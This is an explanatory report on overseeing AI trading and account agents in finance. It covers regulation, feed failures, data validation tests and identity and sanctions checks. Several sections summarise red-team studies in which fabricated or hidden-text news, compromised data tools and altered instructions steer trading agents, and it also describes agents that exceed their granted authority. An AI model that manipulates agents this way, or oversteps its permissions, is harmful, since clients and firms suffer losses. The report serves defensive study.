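# Oversight of autonomous agents in banks and brokers that rely on external data and third-party checks

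## What these agents do and which rules apply

In finance, an autonomous agent is software that plans and takes actions for a firm or its client without a person deciding each step. Most current agents are built on a large language model, the kind of program that reads and writes text in ChatGPT or Claude. Banks and brokers use agents to answer customers, investigate fraud alerts and write code, and some firms now let them place orders, open accounts and move money.

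Much of the information these agents act on comes from outside the firm. The firm buys continuous feeds of prices and news from exchanges, vendors and news agencies. It also uses outside verification services to check, for example, whether applicants are who they claim to be or whether a name appears on a sanctions list. Oversight means keeping the agent's decisions within bounds and being able to account for them afterwards. The firm is responsible for this first, and then its supervisor. Oversight is hard because the firm must answer for decisions that rest on facts it did not produce and are made by software whose reasoning nobody wrote down.

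### Algorithms, scores and agents

Banks and brokers have long automated decisions. An execution algorithm that splits a large order into small ones over the day follows rules that a programmer wrote and a colleague can read. A credit-scoring model calculates a score from an applicant's data, and a loan officer or a fixed cut-off turns that score into a decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, traces the existing oversight of such systems to three assumptions. The first is that someone has written down the logic, so others can inspect it. The second is that the system's state is the firm's book of positions, which staff reconcile every day. The third is that a validated version does the same thing on the same inputs until somebody replaces it through a controlled process.

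Agents built on language models break all three. Nobody has written down their logic, and the rationales they generate in free text can misstate why they acted. They keep notes between sessions, which can become corrupted without triggering any risk control. They may make different decisions on identical inputs. The company that hosts the underlying model can also update it, leaving the firm running a version it has not validated.

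Some of the differences between agents and existing models are a matter of degree, since firms already run machine-learning models that are hard to inspect and often retrained. Memory and the choice of steps are larger departures. Agents can remember earlier cases, whereas a scoring model does not retain information about one day's applicants when it scores the next day's. An execution algorithm follows fixed steps to do one job, but an agent instructed to "keep this portfolio within its risk limits" decides what to look up and what to do.

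### The working cycle

Each cycle starts when software around the model assembles a text for it to read, containing the client's holdings and instructions from the firm's own systems, the latest prices, recent headlines, and the agent's stored notes. The model receives no other information about the current market. If the text gives a price without its arrival time, the model cannot tell a fresh price from one that is twenty minutes old.

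When the model needs more information, it calls a tool. It writes a short structured request, such as the name of a quote function and a ticker symbol. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result as text. Tools can connect the model to exchanges, internal databases and verification services. A conventional system runs its sanctions check at a fixed point in the code, but an agent may choose which tools to call and in what order. A check is therefore compulsory only if software outside the model blocks the action until the check has cleared.

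The model then chooses whether to gather more data, do nothing, refer the case to a person, or act. Some designs, as Ren and colleagues describe, copy the structure of a trading firm. Separate agents take the roles of analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager, and debate before one of them trades. In every design, the written reasons that accompany a decision are also generated text, not a record of the computation that produced the decision.

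An agent acts through tool calls, the same way it looks up information. A request to buy 2,000 shares has much the same form as a request for their price, but the two differ in the permission the firm has attached to each. The tool call is also the natural place for hard limits, which are caps on orders or losses set in ordinary software that the agent cannot change.

Finally, the agent stores information that may be useful later. Ren and colleagues show the danger with an invented trade. On day 1, an altered headline reports an upgrade of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the agent makes a note that the stock has good prospects. Because of that note, it orders 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. By day 9, the position has lost money and a review begins. A reviewer who checked only what the news feed delivered on day 5 could find every item genuine and miss the cause.

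### An example broker

A fictional broker with 20,000 client accounts uses an agent to rebalance portfolios, place the resulting orders, open new accounts and release withdrawals. The agent makes 4,000 decisions an hour, or one every 0.9 seconds. Over an eight-hour day, that is 32,000 decisions, an average of 1.6 per client account.

The broker buys its prices from one feed and its news from another, and a single vendor carries out its identity and sanctions checks. Each of the three is a shared check, meaning one data source, verification service or checking model on which many decisions depend. A rebalancing order needs a price and perhaps the news, while a new account needs the vendor's checks. The broker has no second source that would reveal an error in any of the three.

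### How far firms use agents

The best figures on autonomy come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. They published it on 26 October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire with its detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105:

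| What the firm reported | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Has deployed AI agents | 80% |
| Uses agents to support human decisions | 80% |
| Has agents that carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Has agents with conditional autonomy, where a person approves certain actions | 22% |
| Has broadly autonomous agents, with limited human involvement in real time | 2% |
| Uses or plans within a year to use agents for trades, payments or approving customer outcomes | at most 9% for any one use |

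The categories overlap, and 2% of the 105 firms is only two firms. Because the sample is small and the firms reported on themselves, the two regulators present the results as evidence about the participants, not a full assessment of the sector. Even so, the results show that agents are common in British finance but few trade or make payments on their own. The large American firms JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report.

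A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, seems to contradict this. It found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, as CIO Dive reports. The difference is probably mostly in how the surveys define "autonomy". 93% of 62% is about 58% of firms, which is not far from the 46% in the British table if "autonomy" includes any agent that carries out actions within set rules. Any figure for "autonomous agents in finance" therefore means little unless one knows which level of autonomy it counts.

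According to DIGIT, 94% of the surveyed firms had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Outside companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier.

Retail brokerage has moved faster. Robinhood, an American broker with roughly 29 million customers, opened its platform to customers' own agents in May 2026. By late September, more than 150,000 customers, or about one in 200, had opened agentic trading accounts, according to the company's announcement (Robinhood, 2026). On 29 September it announced agents inside its app for people with no technical knowledge. A coming feature, Loops, will let customers turn a strategy into a standing instruction, such as to check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold.

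Robinhood also reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times for each of 150,000 accounts. These uses include price lookups as well as trades, although Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described the agents as "transacting" that often. The figure fits the cycle above, in which an agent reads and queries far more than it trades.

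The Robinhood agent depends heavily on outside data. By default it can draw on dozens of market data sources, and customers can subscribe to more from 11 companies, including options activity, weather forecasts and social-media chatter. Two safeguards limit the agent. It can reach only the money placed in a separate account, and the customer must approve each trade manually unless the customer switches this requirement off. Switching it off would move an account from low on the British ladder to near the top, so the number of accounts alone does not show how much autonomy customers have granted. Roberts adds that eToro, Public and Coinbase already let customers connect their own agents.

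### The rules as they stand

In the United States and the United Kingdom, the rules for an agent are mostly those that already apply to the firm running it. They include duties to supervise, keep records and control orders before they reach the market. The UK also holds named senior managers accountable. Since late 2025, regulators have mostly added commentary on how these duties apply.

American brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, defines AI agents as "systems or programs that can perform and complete tasks autonomously, without human intervention". He adds that they plan, decide and act towards a goal without predefined rules. FINRA has seen firms explore six types of agent, including trade execution agents, which analyse the market,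 form strategies and carry out transactions. Another type watches trading and money-laundering alerts for misconduct, so at some firms one agent may check the work of another.

Ruppert lists seven risks. An agent may act without a person validating or approving the action. It may exceed the scope or authority that its user gave it or meant to give it. For example, the example broker's agent might have permission to release withdrawals and use it to settle a complaint. Long chains of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace. An agent that works with sensitive data may accidentally store or disclose it. A general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge a specialised task needs. A badly designed reward, the signal that training steers a model towards, can lead the agent to optimise for something that harms investors or markets. The last risk covers the general faults of generative AI, such as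 bias and hallucination (confidently inventing facts). All seven concern the agent itself. The list does not include a wrong price from a vendor, although any of the seven could make the resulting loss larger.

In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's system access and data handling, where to place a person in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and what guardrails should restrict its behaviour. FINRA stated that the report creates no new legal requirements and that firms need not adopt any practice in it that goes beyond existing rules. Those rules, as Ruppert puts it, are intended to be technology neutral, and they still apply when a firm uses generative AI.

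For banks, the main US supervisory guidance on models from 2011 was SR 11-7, which called for staff independent of a model's developers to test its concept, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. A footnote in the new guidance, reproduced in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, describes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes them from its scope.

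SR 26-2 does not cover agentic AI, but the agencies said each bank should use its existing risk management practices to determine suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. The guidance still covers conventional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. If a bank's agent consults a credit score before approving a loan, SR 26-2 applies to the score but not to the agent.

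Roval AI sells software for governing agents and so has an interest in describing a gap, but it reads the text correctly on one point. The agencies define a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Validation checks whether the estimate is accurate, and a person decides what to do with it. With an agent, the question is whether an action was authorized and stayed within bounds. One warning in the guidance does apply directly to agents, which is that several models can go wrong at once through "reliance on common assumptions, data or methodologies". This fairly describes the example broker and its single price feed.

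The FCA set out its expectations of firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November 2026. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they built or bought it. A firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. The Consumer Duty also applies, and it requires firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm and to support them in pursuing their financial goals. Where agents start moving money or making investment decisions at speed, firms must also consider how well their own platforms and those of their commercial partners would withstand disruption.

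Part of the document concerns agents that act for customers. Firms should work out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer gets help if something goes wrong. The FCA also asks them to consider whether they should accept payments on an agent's instruction at all, and what liabilities would follow.

Regulatory texts elsewhere are less specific to agents. According to Ren and colleagues, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), in a February 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading, holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they obtain from third parties and extends its expectations on governance and explainability to AI. British bank supervisors rely on model-risk principles that apply regardless of the technology, according to the summary in regalert.today's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on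 AI* (2026). Canada's bank supervisor explicitly mentions AI and machine learning in its model-risk guideline, E-23, which takes effect in May 2027.

### Whether existing rules are enough

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs who scrutinise financial policy, accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The committee found that their current positions exposed the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm", Maddock-Jones reports in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the MPs wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on how much assurance a senior manager must have to answer for harm that an AI system causes. They did not ask for a new AI statute.

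US state attorneys general warned Congress in September 2026 that AI threatens the financial system. They want lawmakers to take the opposite approach from the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

One reason regulators give for holding back is that AI is developing faster than earlier technologies did. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance led by executive director Sheldon Mills, concludes that this pace is no reason to "rush to write rules". Mills prefers to judge firms by the outcomes their customers get. The American agencies also cited AI's novelty in their footnote. Another reason is that existing duties already apply to agents. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters that the regulator would use the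 senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty to hold bosses responsible, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

The Bank of England's deputy governor rejected the charge that the Bank has been passive in a letter to the Treasury Committee on 1 April (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the Bank is running scenario analyses and simulations, including tests for herding, in which many trading agents move the same way at once.

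The pace of change is a good argument against detailed technical rules. A regulator that had prescribed tests for the agents of early 2025 would by now be enforcing tests for products that hardly anyone uses. Pace is a weaker argument against defining adequate evidence, which is closer to what the committee requested. A technology-neutral rule establishes who is responsible, but leaves the example broker unsure whether a sample of 50 decisions a day is enough supervision for 32,000, or whether it may rely on a vendor's own assurance that the sanctions check works. Ropes & Gray, citing a joint blog by the FCA and the data protection regulator, note that some firms have held back from third-party AI tools because they were unsure who would answer for automated decisions. Without clearer standards, a firm that does deploy such tools can find out later that its evidence was inadequate.

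British rules are more consistently "technology neutral" than American ones. The British principles and FINRA's rules cover agents because they make no exception for them, but SR 26-2 excludes them. An American bank therefore has less guidance for its agent than for an ordinary credit model, even though the agent can do more damage in a short time.

Duties on individual firms may also miss harm that arises between them. FCA executive Mills says that as firms and consumers delegate more, risk shifts from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. For example, all the brokers in a market could test their own agents properly and still use the same news feed.

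The FCA's November document answers part of the criticism by telling firms what they must be able to explain about their agents, though it does this mostly through questions and leaves firms to judge what a sufficient answer would be. It is firmer about who counts as a financial firm. Albu reports that a company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation, depending on what its agents do. In the United States that boundary is less settled. Robinhood holds that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows one is in much the same position as someone who asked a friend or the internet. Roberts writes that it is still unclear who would be liable if such an agent caused a loss.

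## Market data and news feeds: how they fail and how they are tested

A price or headline passes through several companies' computers before it reaches an agent, and any of them can delay, lose or change it. The model receives only the final text, so the firm has to test the data with ordinary software first.

### From the exchange to the agent

A price starts as a trade. An exchange matches a buyer and a seller at, say, $100.02, timestamps the trade and sends it to subscribers of its feed. It also reports the trade to a securities information processor (SIP), which merges trades and quotes from all the exchanges into a consolidated feed. The United States has two main processors. According to The Stack, the Consolidated Tape Association (CTA) oversees the one for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), and UTP oversees the one for Nasdaq-listed shares. A vendor takes the consolidated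 feed, or the exchanges' own feeds, converts it to its own format and resells it. The broker's software stores the latest value for each share and copies it into the model's input when the agent calls its quote function.

Many faults at exchanges are ordinary. On 15 July 2024, a server failure at MIAX, an American options exchange, cut off the backup copy of several feeds for symbols beginning with T to Y, according to MIAX's *Secondary (B Side) Market Data Services for ToM, cToM, MOR, and AIS* (2024). The primary copy kept working, so a firm that received both copies lost no data.

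Processors also fail. MIAX's *CTA SIP experienced a Processing Issue* (2023) reports one such fault without giving a cause. A short fault may never count as an official outage, because amendments to the CTA's governing plan (published on govinfo) define an outage as a loss of accurate data that lasts longer than the agreed time for switching to backup equipment. A broker can trade on bad prices for a while before anyone declares an outage. Sometimes the data stops entirely, as in the spring of 2024, when the S&P 500 index had no live price for more than an hour (The Lewiston Tribune, 2024).

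Vendors introduce errors of their own when they process data. London shares trade in pence, so a vendor that labels the price as pounds makes it 100 times too high. A wrong security identifier attaches a correct price to the wrong company, or to the wrong share class of the right company. If the vendor resends messages after an interruption, software that does not filter out the duplicates will count the same trades twice and overstate the volume.

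The broker's own software can hide these failures. If the vendor's connection drops, the quote function still returns the last stored price as quickly as usual. An intruder who takes over the quote function can make it return any price, and the answer looks the same to the model as a genuine one.

A headline can start with a company, a regulator, a reporter or anyone with a social-media account. A news agency distributes the text, or the firm's software copies it from a web page. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes the next steps as deciding which company the headline concerns and scoring its tone between −1 and 1. An agent may skip the score and read the headline directly. A late headline describes a price move that has already happened. Twenty websites that republish one agency's report can look like 20 separate reports. Someone can also alter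 the text before the firm's software reads it, including in ways a human reader would not see.

### Five tests, in order

The first test is for staleness, the age of a piece of data when the agent uses it:

age = time now − source time; accept if 0 ≤ age ≤ limit

The age of a price must be measured from the exchange's time stamp. If the software uses the time its own quote function answered, a price from a dead connection will always look new. A negative age means that two clocks disagree, which is itself a fault. The right age limit depends on the job. It might be two seconds for an order in a busy share and much longer for a monthly report. The last trade in a rarely traded share may be an hour old while the feed is working perfectly, so for these shares the software can test the age of the latest quote, or of the "heartbeat" messages that many feeds send when nothing else is happening.

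The second test looks for lost messages. Each message on a feed usually carries a sequence number, one higher than the last:

missing messages = new number − previous number − 1

If message 5,004 arrives directly after message 5,001, two messages are missing. If a message's number is the same as or lower than the previous one, the message is a duplicate or out of order. This test covers only one link in the chain, so it can't detect messages that a vendor lost before renumbering the rest.

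Next comes a price band around recent trades:

lower limit = R × (1 − p); upper limit = R × (1 + p)

Here R is a reference price and p is the largest move the firm will accept without further checks. American exchanges apply the same formula to the whole market under a system called limit up-limit down. It prevents trades outside the band and pauses trading after larger moves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, describes it in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024). In this system, R is the mean price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, p is 5% for those in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 index and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands.

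With R at $100 and p at 5%, the band runs from $95 to $105. It would catch the mix-up of pence and pounds, but it would pass a price of $101 from the wrong company. If R is a mean, one false trade can distort it. Four trades at $100 and one false trade at $10 have a mean of $82, which moves the band to between $77.90 and $86.10, and the next genuine trade at $100 then fails. The median of the same five trades is still $100, so a firm's own band should use the median. Even with a good band, a price that fails needs further checking before it is judged false, since companies do sometimes lose 30% of their value in a minute.

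The fourth test compares sources:

m = median of the readings; accept reading x if |x − m| ÷ m ≤ d

Suppose that three vendors report prices of 100.02, 100.05 and 10.00, and that the tolerance d is 0.5%. The median is 100.02, and the software rejects the third price because it is 90% away. If two of the vendors resell the same faulty feed, the prices might instead be 10.00, 10.00 and 100.05. The median is then 10.00, so the software accepts both false prices and rejects the correct one.

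To avoid this, the software has to count the data's origins instead of its vendors. If it first merges the two copies, it has two readings, 10.00 and 100.05. It cannot tell from these alone which is wrong, but the disagreement is a reason to stop. Recent trades near $100 would show that 10.00 is wrong, provided they did not come from the faulty feed too. The example broker has only one price feed, so it can run the first three tests but not this one.

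The fifth test checks provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and when it arrived, which is needed to merge copies. The software labels each item with its original publisher, source time, arrival time and the companies that handled it, then checks that the label is complete. A digital signature can also prove that the text has not changed since the publisher sent it, but not that the text is true. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's real account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House.

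Checks on news rely mostly on provenance, because a headline can't be tested against a 5% band as a price can. A headline needs corroboration, meaning confirmation by a second source that did not copy the first. Twenty sites carrying the same agency report count as one source. If a headline reports that a regulator has fined a company, the regulator's own website is a better second source than another newspaper.

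Ordinary software can enforce a different response to each failure:

| Failed test | Response |
|---|---|
| Age limit | Request a new value. Place no new orders in that share until one arrives. |
| Sequence gap | Fetch the lost messages or switch to the backup copy. Treat the affected shares as having no price in the meantime. |
| Price band | Hold the order. Compare the price with another source or a related security, and refer the case to a person if they disagree. |
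| Source agreement | Hold the order unless most of the independent origins agree. |
| Provenance | Let the agent look for corroboration, but not trade on the item or save it in its notes. |

When a test fails, the software should give the model an explicit message such as "price unavailable since 10:14", because the model may fill a blank field with a plausible number. The agent should still be able to cancel open orders while it waits, since some may be based on the same bad price.

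### The false Berkshire price of 3 June 2024

On 3 June 2024, the market's own price bands were wrong. In a statement quoted by The Stack, the CTA blamed a new software release at its processor. The affected shares had paused between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m., and the CTA switched to a second data centre that still ran the previous version. NYSE's spokesperson said up to 40 symbols were affected, and a later update listed 49, according to FTF News.

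At about 9:50 on June 3, 2024, Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway fell from about $622,000 to about $185 within seconds, according to *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024), a letter to the SEC. Galik runs Interactive Brokers, a large online broker that lost money that day and wanted the rules changed. NYSE halted trading in the shares. The official explanation, that the price bands were wrong, accounts for the halts better than for the trades. The trader Joe Saluzzi objected in Markets Media that wrong bands alone could not explain trades at such prices, because the trades should first have used up the orders at better prices.

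NYSE did not cancel the false trades before it reopened the share at 11:35:54. Until then, the consolidated feed kept showing about $185 as the last price. Customers saw it and sent market orders, which accept whatever price is available. The share reopened at $648,000 and climbed to $741,971 in 98 seconds, and many of those customers bought as the price rose.

Fortune (2024) reports that NYSE eventually cancelled the Berkshire trades at or below $603,718.30. The exchanges refused to cancel the higher-priced trades because they had taken place within the published price bands. Interactive Brokers took over a substantial part of its customers' trades. It lost about $48 million, and NYSE denied its compensation claims, according to its *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024).

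An agent with a rule to buy shares after a sharp fall could have made the same mistake as these customers. An age test would not have helped at 9:50, because the $185 trades were new. A sequence test would have caught the fault only if it had also dropped messages. A 10% band around $622,000 ($559,800 to $684,200) would have rejected the price, but the firm would have had to calculate the band itself, since the official bands came from the processor that was failing. The firm could also have compared the price with Berkshire's Class B shares, which were down only 1.1% while the Class A shares showed a loss of 99.97%, according to Sharecast's *NYSE technical glitch prompts trading halt on Berkshire Hathaway shares*.

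The false price was an hour and three-quarters old when the share reopened, so an age limit of even ten minutes would have excluded it. The later peak, by contrast, came from real trades, but at prices 19% above the level before the fault. The official band had moved up with them because its reference price averages only the last few minutes. Galik asked the SEC to give the last orderly price before a halt substantial weight in the new reference price, with that weight falling to zero over five to ten minutes. A broker can apply the same weighting in its own software without waiting for a rule.

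An earlier failure at NYSE shows how data can go missing without any error message. In 2023 the exchange did not run opening auctions in 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities, and its staff did not know until about 10:09 a.m., according to an SEC order. The first trade after the auction normally sets the reference price for the bands. The failure led to trading pauses in 84 securities and thousands of cancelled trades, as Markets Media reports, and NYSE agreed to pay a $9 million penalty. Testing each message as it arrives cannot catch this kind of fault. The software needs a list of the messages it expects, such as an opening price for each share by a certain time, and an alarm for any that do not arrive.

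### What false data does to a single agent

No one has reported that a language model read the $185 price in 2024. Evidence on how models respond to bad data therefore comes from experiments, nearly all of which use deliberate manipulation.

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, gave agents $5,000 each and replayed one October of market data for about 100 large Nasdaq shares, without trading costs. They tested an adaptive agent, which chose its own tools, and a procedural one, which followed fixed steps. In one experiment they left the prices alone and fed the agents invented news:

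| Agent and news | Return over the month | Volatility | Largest holding in one share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no added news | 7.81% | 13.70% | 39% |
| Adaptive, genuine news | 11.59% | 30.19% | 80% |
| Adaptive, fabricated news | 5.26% | 18.49% | 77% |
| Procedural, fabricated news | 5.83% | 8.48% | 19% |

Either kind of news led the adaptive agent to put more than three-quarters of its money into one share at some point. Yan and colleagues describe the procedural agent's 5.83% return as close to its normal result, but the comparison is doubtful because its clean runs elsewhere in the study returned only 0.91% and 0.99%. The procedural agent's small positions are better evidence that fixed steps limit the damage.

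A second experiment replaced the agent's data tool with a compromised one. It returned false prices for Microsoft and Apple, which fell about 60% one day and recovered the next, and false news to match. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two shares during the invented crash and sold everything after the invented recovery. On the third day it treated nine Apple shares it had sold as if it still owned them. A simple price band would have stopped the first purchase. Comparing the price with the news would not have helped, because both came through the same compromised tool.

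Rizvani and colleagues tested a more conventional trading program, in which a language model scores headlines and a second model forecasts prices. They altered headlines about a traded share on a single day in a 14-month simulation, in ways a human reader could not see. One change stopped the program from linking the headline to the company, and another reversed the headline's apparent tone. FinBERT, a small language model for financial text, failed on 99% of headlines altered in the first way and 67% of those altered in the second. The worst case cut the annual return by 17.7 percentage points, but the average loss was 3.67 points, according to Ren and colleagues. A survey of 27 practitioners supported the assumption that real firms build such systems this way. The attack is serious, but software can remove hidden text and standardise look-alike characters before a model reads the headline.

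*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested more persistent false news. Each day, a program made small changes to the meaning of genuine Bitcoin news, favouring the kinds of change that had worked on the agent before. Over 60 days in 2023, 69% of the news items the agent retrieved were fake, and it changed its decision on 16 days (26.67%). When the agent also received a summary of recent price history, this fell to 11 days (18.33%). The improvement is plausible, but a difference of five decisions might be due to the model's ordinary variability. The attack also changed part of the agent's own instructions, which a forger outside the firm could not normally do. Without that part of the attack, the agent still changed 23.33% of its decisions.

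The agent's return hardly changed, falling from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three other methods of writing false news changed fewer decisions and raised the return, in one case to 52.73%. When Yan and colleagues falsified the adaptive agent's record of its holdings, its return also rose, from 7.81% to 9.83%, because it kept buying a share that went up. The procedural agent lost 61% from a comparable falsification. Rizvani and colleagues note that their system stayed profitable under attack, so its owner would probably not have noticed. Profit is therefore an unreliable way to detect bad data, and a firm has to test the data itself.

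Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, come closest to explaining why models act on false items. Their simple agent, built on the old and cheap model GPT-4o-mini, made roughly 10,000 decisions on 15 American shares. Fabricated information changed its decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for text containing new instructions. The decision never changed in 150 control runs with no false item, so chance does not explain the result.

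The wording of false items mattered more than their claims. Some items changed every decision, but changed none when Wang and Saxena removed a named source or a sign of urgency and left the claim as it was. Text that presented several sources as agreeing worked 62% of the time, although it all came from one forger. The agent had treated apparent corroboration as real. GPT-5 did no better than smaller models against the strongest kind of false report, though it too is now an old model.

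Genuine breaking news, like forged news, names its sources and sounds urgent. Wang and Saxena conclude that a filter that reads only the text cannot tell them apart, and that the defender needs provenance or information about the market and the agent's own position. This is a good argument for keeping provenance labels outside the model's control, because a forger can write the label if it is just another line of text.

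### Why ordinary faults get less study

None of these experiments delays a price, drops a message or sends the same trade twice. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave three newer models 108 market snapshots each and varied the price moves, headlines and positions, but it supplied every price. Ren and colleagues say that research on overseeing trading agents covers data inputs better than any other stage, but much of the work they describe on inputs concerns manipulated data or models whose training data already included the outcome.

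One practical reason is that a researcher can write a false headline and count how many decisions it changes, whereas creating realistic faults requires records of how feeds break, and exchanges, vendors and brokers hold most of those records. The public notices are brief. MIAX gave the cause of its 2024 fault as "a server failure", and it gave no cause for the CTA fault of 2023. Backtests also tend to run on historical data that has already been cleaned of errors.

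Trading systems have used age limits and sequence numbers for decades, and the same tests work just as well in front of an agent, but they solve only part of the problem. A conventional program that receives no price follows whatever rule its programmer wrote for that case, whereas an agent may look elsewhere for a price, reuse one from its notes or make one up. The experiments above do not measure how often agents do each. Until someone measures this, a firm should assume that its agent handles missing data badly and test it by cutting off the feed in a simulation.

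### Waiting for a second source

Every test that holds an order costs time, and some true news loses its value quickly. Let q be the chance that an item is false, L the loss from acting on a false item, and G the gain that the firm misses by waiting when the item is true. If waiting reliably exposes false items, it is the better choice when

q × L > (1 − q) × G, or equivalently q > G ÷ (G + L)

Suppose that acting on a false news item loses 5% of the position, and waiting for confirmation of a true one costs 0.2%. The firm should wait if more than 3.8% of items (about one in 26) are false. If waiting costs 2%, the threshold rises to 29%.

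For news from the open web, G is probably small. *Track or Follow?* (2026) tested a trading system that read such news and found no detectable gain. The rank correlation between the system's forecasts and later returns was −0.024, with an interval from −0.061 to 0.014. The link between news and prices was strongest on the day of the event, which suggests that the market had usually moved before the agent could trade. The test could have missed a small gain, because the system recovered only about 37% of an artificial signal planted in the data. Even so, an agent that reads web news seems to lose little by waiting a few minutes.

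A firm that pays for fast news and trades on it within seconds has less time to check it. Wang and Saxena estimate that a tradable news advantage lasts seconds to minutes, so a slow check could use up the whole gain. Such a firm can decide in advance which publishers its agent may act on without corroboration. Waiting is also harder when there is bad news about a share the client already owns, because the loss may grow in the meantime. But a forger may be trying to cause that sale, so the firm should not release the order on urgency alone.

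Firms can also place part of an order while they wait for confirmation. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a single false item led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. A $2,000 cap on any trade based on one unconfirmed source would have cut that exposure by seven-eighths, and the agent could still have bought the rest after confirmation.

The choice is easy for the example broker. Its agent rebalances portfolios that have drifted over weeks, so a few more minutes cost its clients almost nothing. But the broker would first have to buy a second price feed and make sure the new vendor does not resell the feed it already has.

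## External checks of identity, sanctions, credit and prices

A broker can check a price against other prices, but it usually knows only what a new applicant has entered on a form, so it pays a verification service to check those details. The service returns a score or a word like "clear", and the agent gets almost no information about how the service reached that result.

### Checking an identity

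The customer-identification rule, as republished by CustomsMobile, requires US brokers to obtain a name, date of birth, address and identification number before they open an account for an individual. When someone applies to the example broker, the agent makes a tool call that sends these details to the vendor, often with a photograph of an identity document and a short video of the applicant's face. Ordinary software should copy the details from the form, because a model that retypes an unusual name may "correct" its spelling, and the vendor would then look up somebody else.

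The vendor compares the details with records from credit bureaus and public databases. It also checks whether the document looks genuine and whether its photograph matches the face in the video. It combines the results into a score, say 72 out of 100. The broker sets the ranges in advance, for example approval from 80 upwards, review by a person from 50 to 79, and refusal below 50. At 72, the agent may request a second document or pass the case to staff. The account-opening software has to block any other action, because the agent might otherwise approve an application that scores close to 80.

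The US rule requires the broker's procedures to let it form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", without setting a pass mark. The broker can finish verification within a reasonable time after opening the account, but its procedures should cover what the customer may do in the meantime and when to close the account if verification fails.

AI-generated images weaken the parts of this check that rely on pictures. The Treasury and the SEC warned when they adopted the rule in 2003 that identity documents may be fraudulent, according to the release on govinfo. They encouraged brokers to use other methods even for customers who had shown a document. That warning matters more now because a forger can generate both the document and the face, so a match between them proves very little. The digital signature in a passport's chip is better evidence, and so are records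 that the applicant did not supply, but a thief with stolen personal details can still pass a comparison with a credit file.

A vendor's detection rate applies only to the kinds of forgery it tested. Software tested on edited scans and printed masks may miss images from a current generator, or fake video that an attacker feeds to the app in place of the camera's. The broker should ask for a recent detection rate for both generated images and substituted video. If the vendor has none, the broker should not approve anyone on images or video alone.

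### Screening names against sanctions lists

Sanctions lists name people and organisations with whom a firm may not do business. The agent sends the customer's name, date of birth and nationality, and the service compares the name with every name and alias on the lists. An exact comparison would miss too many variants, so services commonly use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are. One method, Levenshtein distance, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other:

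similarity = 100 × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer name)

Abdurrahman is a Turkish spelling of the Arabic name Abd al-Rahman. If the software treats the hyphen as a space, it needs four edits to turn one spelling into the other. The longer spelling has 13 characters, so the similarity score is 69. Havin Bank and Haven Bank could be two different companies, but their names differ by one edit in ten characters and score 90. With a threshold of 85, the service would miss the match between the two spellings and flag the two banks as a match. If the banks are different companies, no other threshold would get both cases right, because the banks' names score higher than the two spellings.

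A score at or above the threshold creates an alert, which a first-level analyst either clears or passes to an investigator. Language models could help with the matching, the analyst's job, or both.

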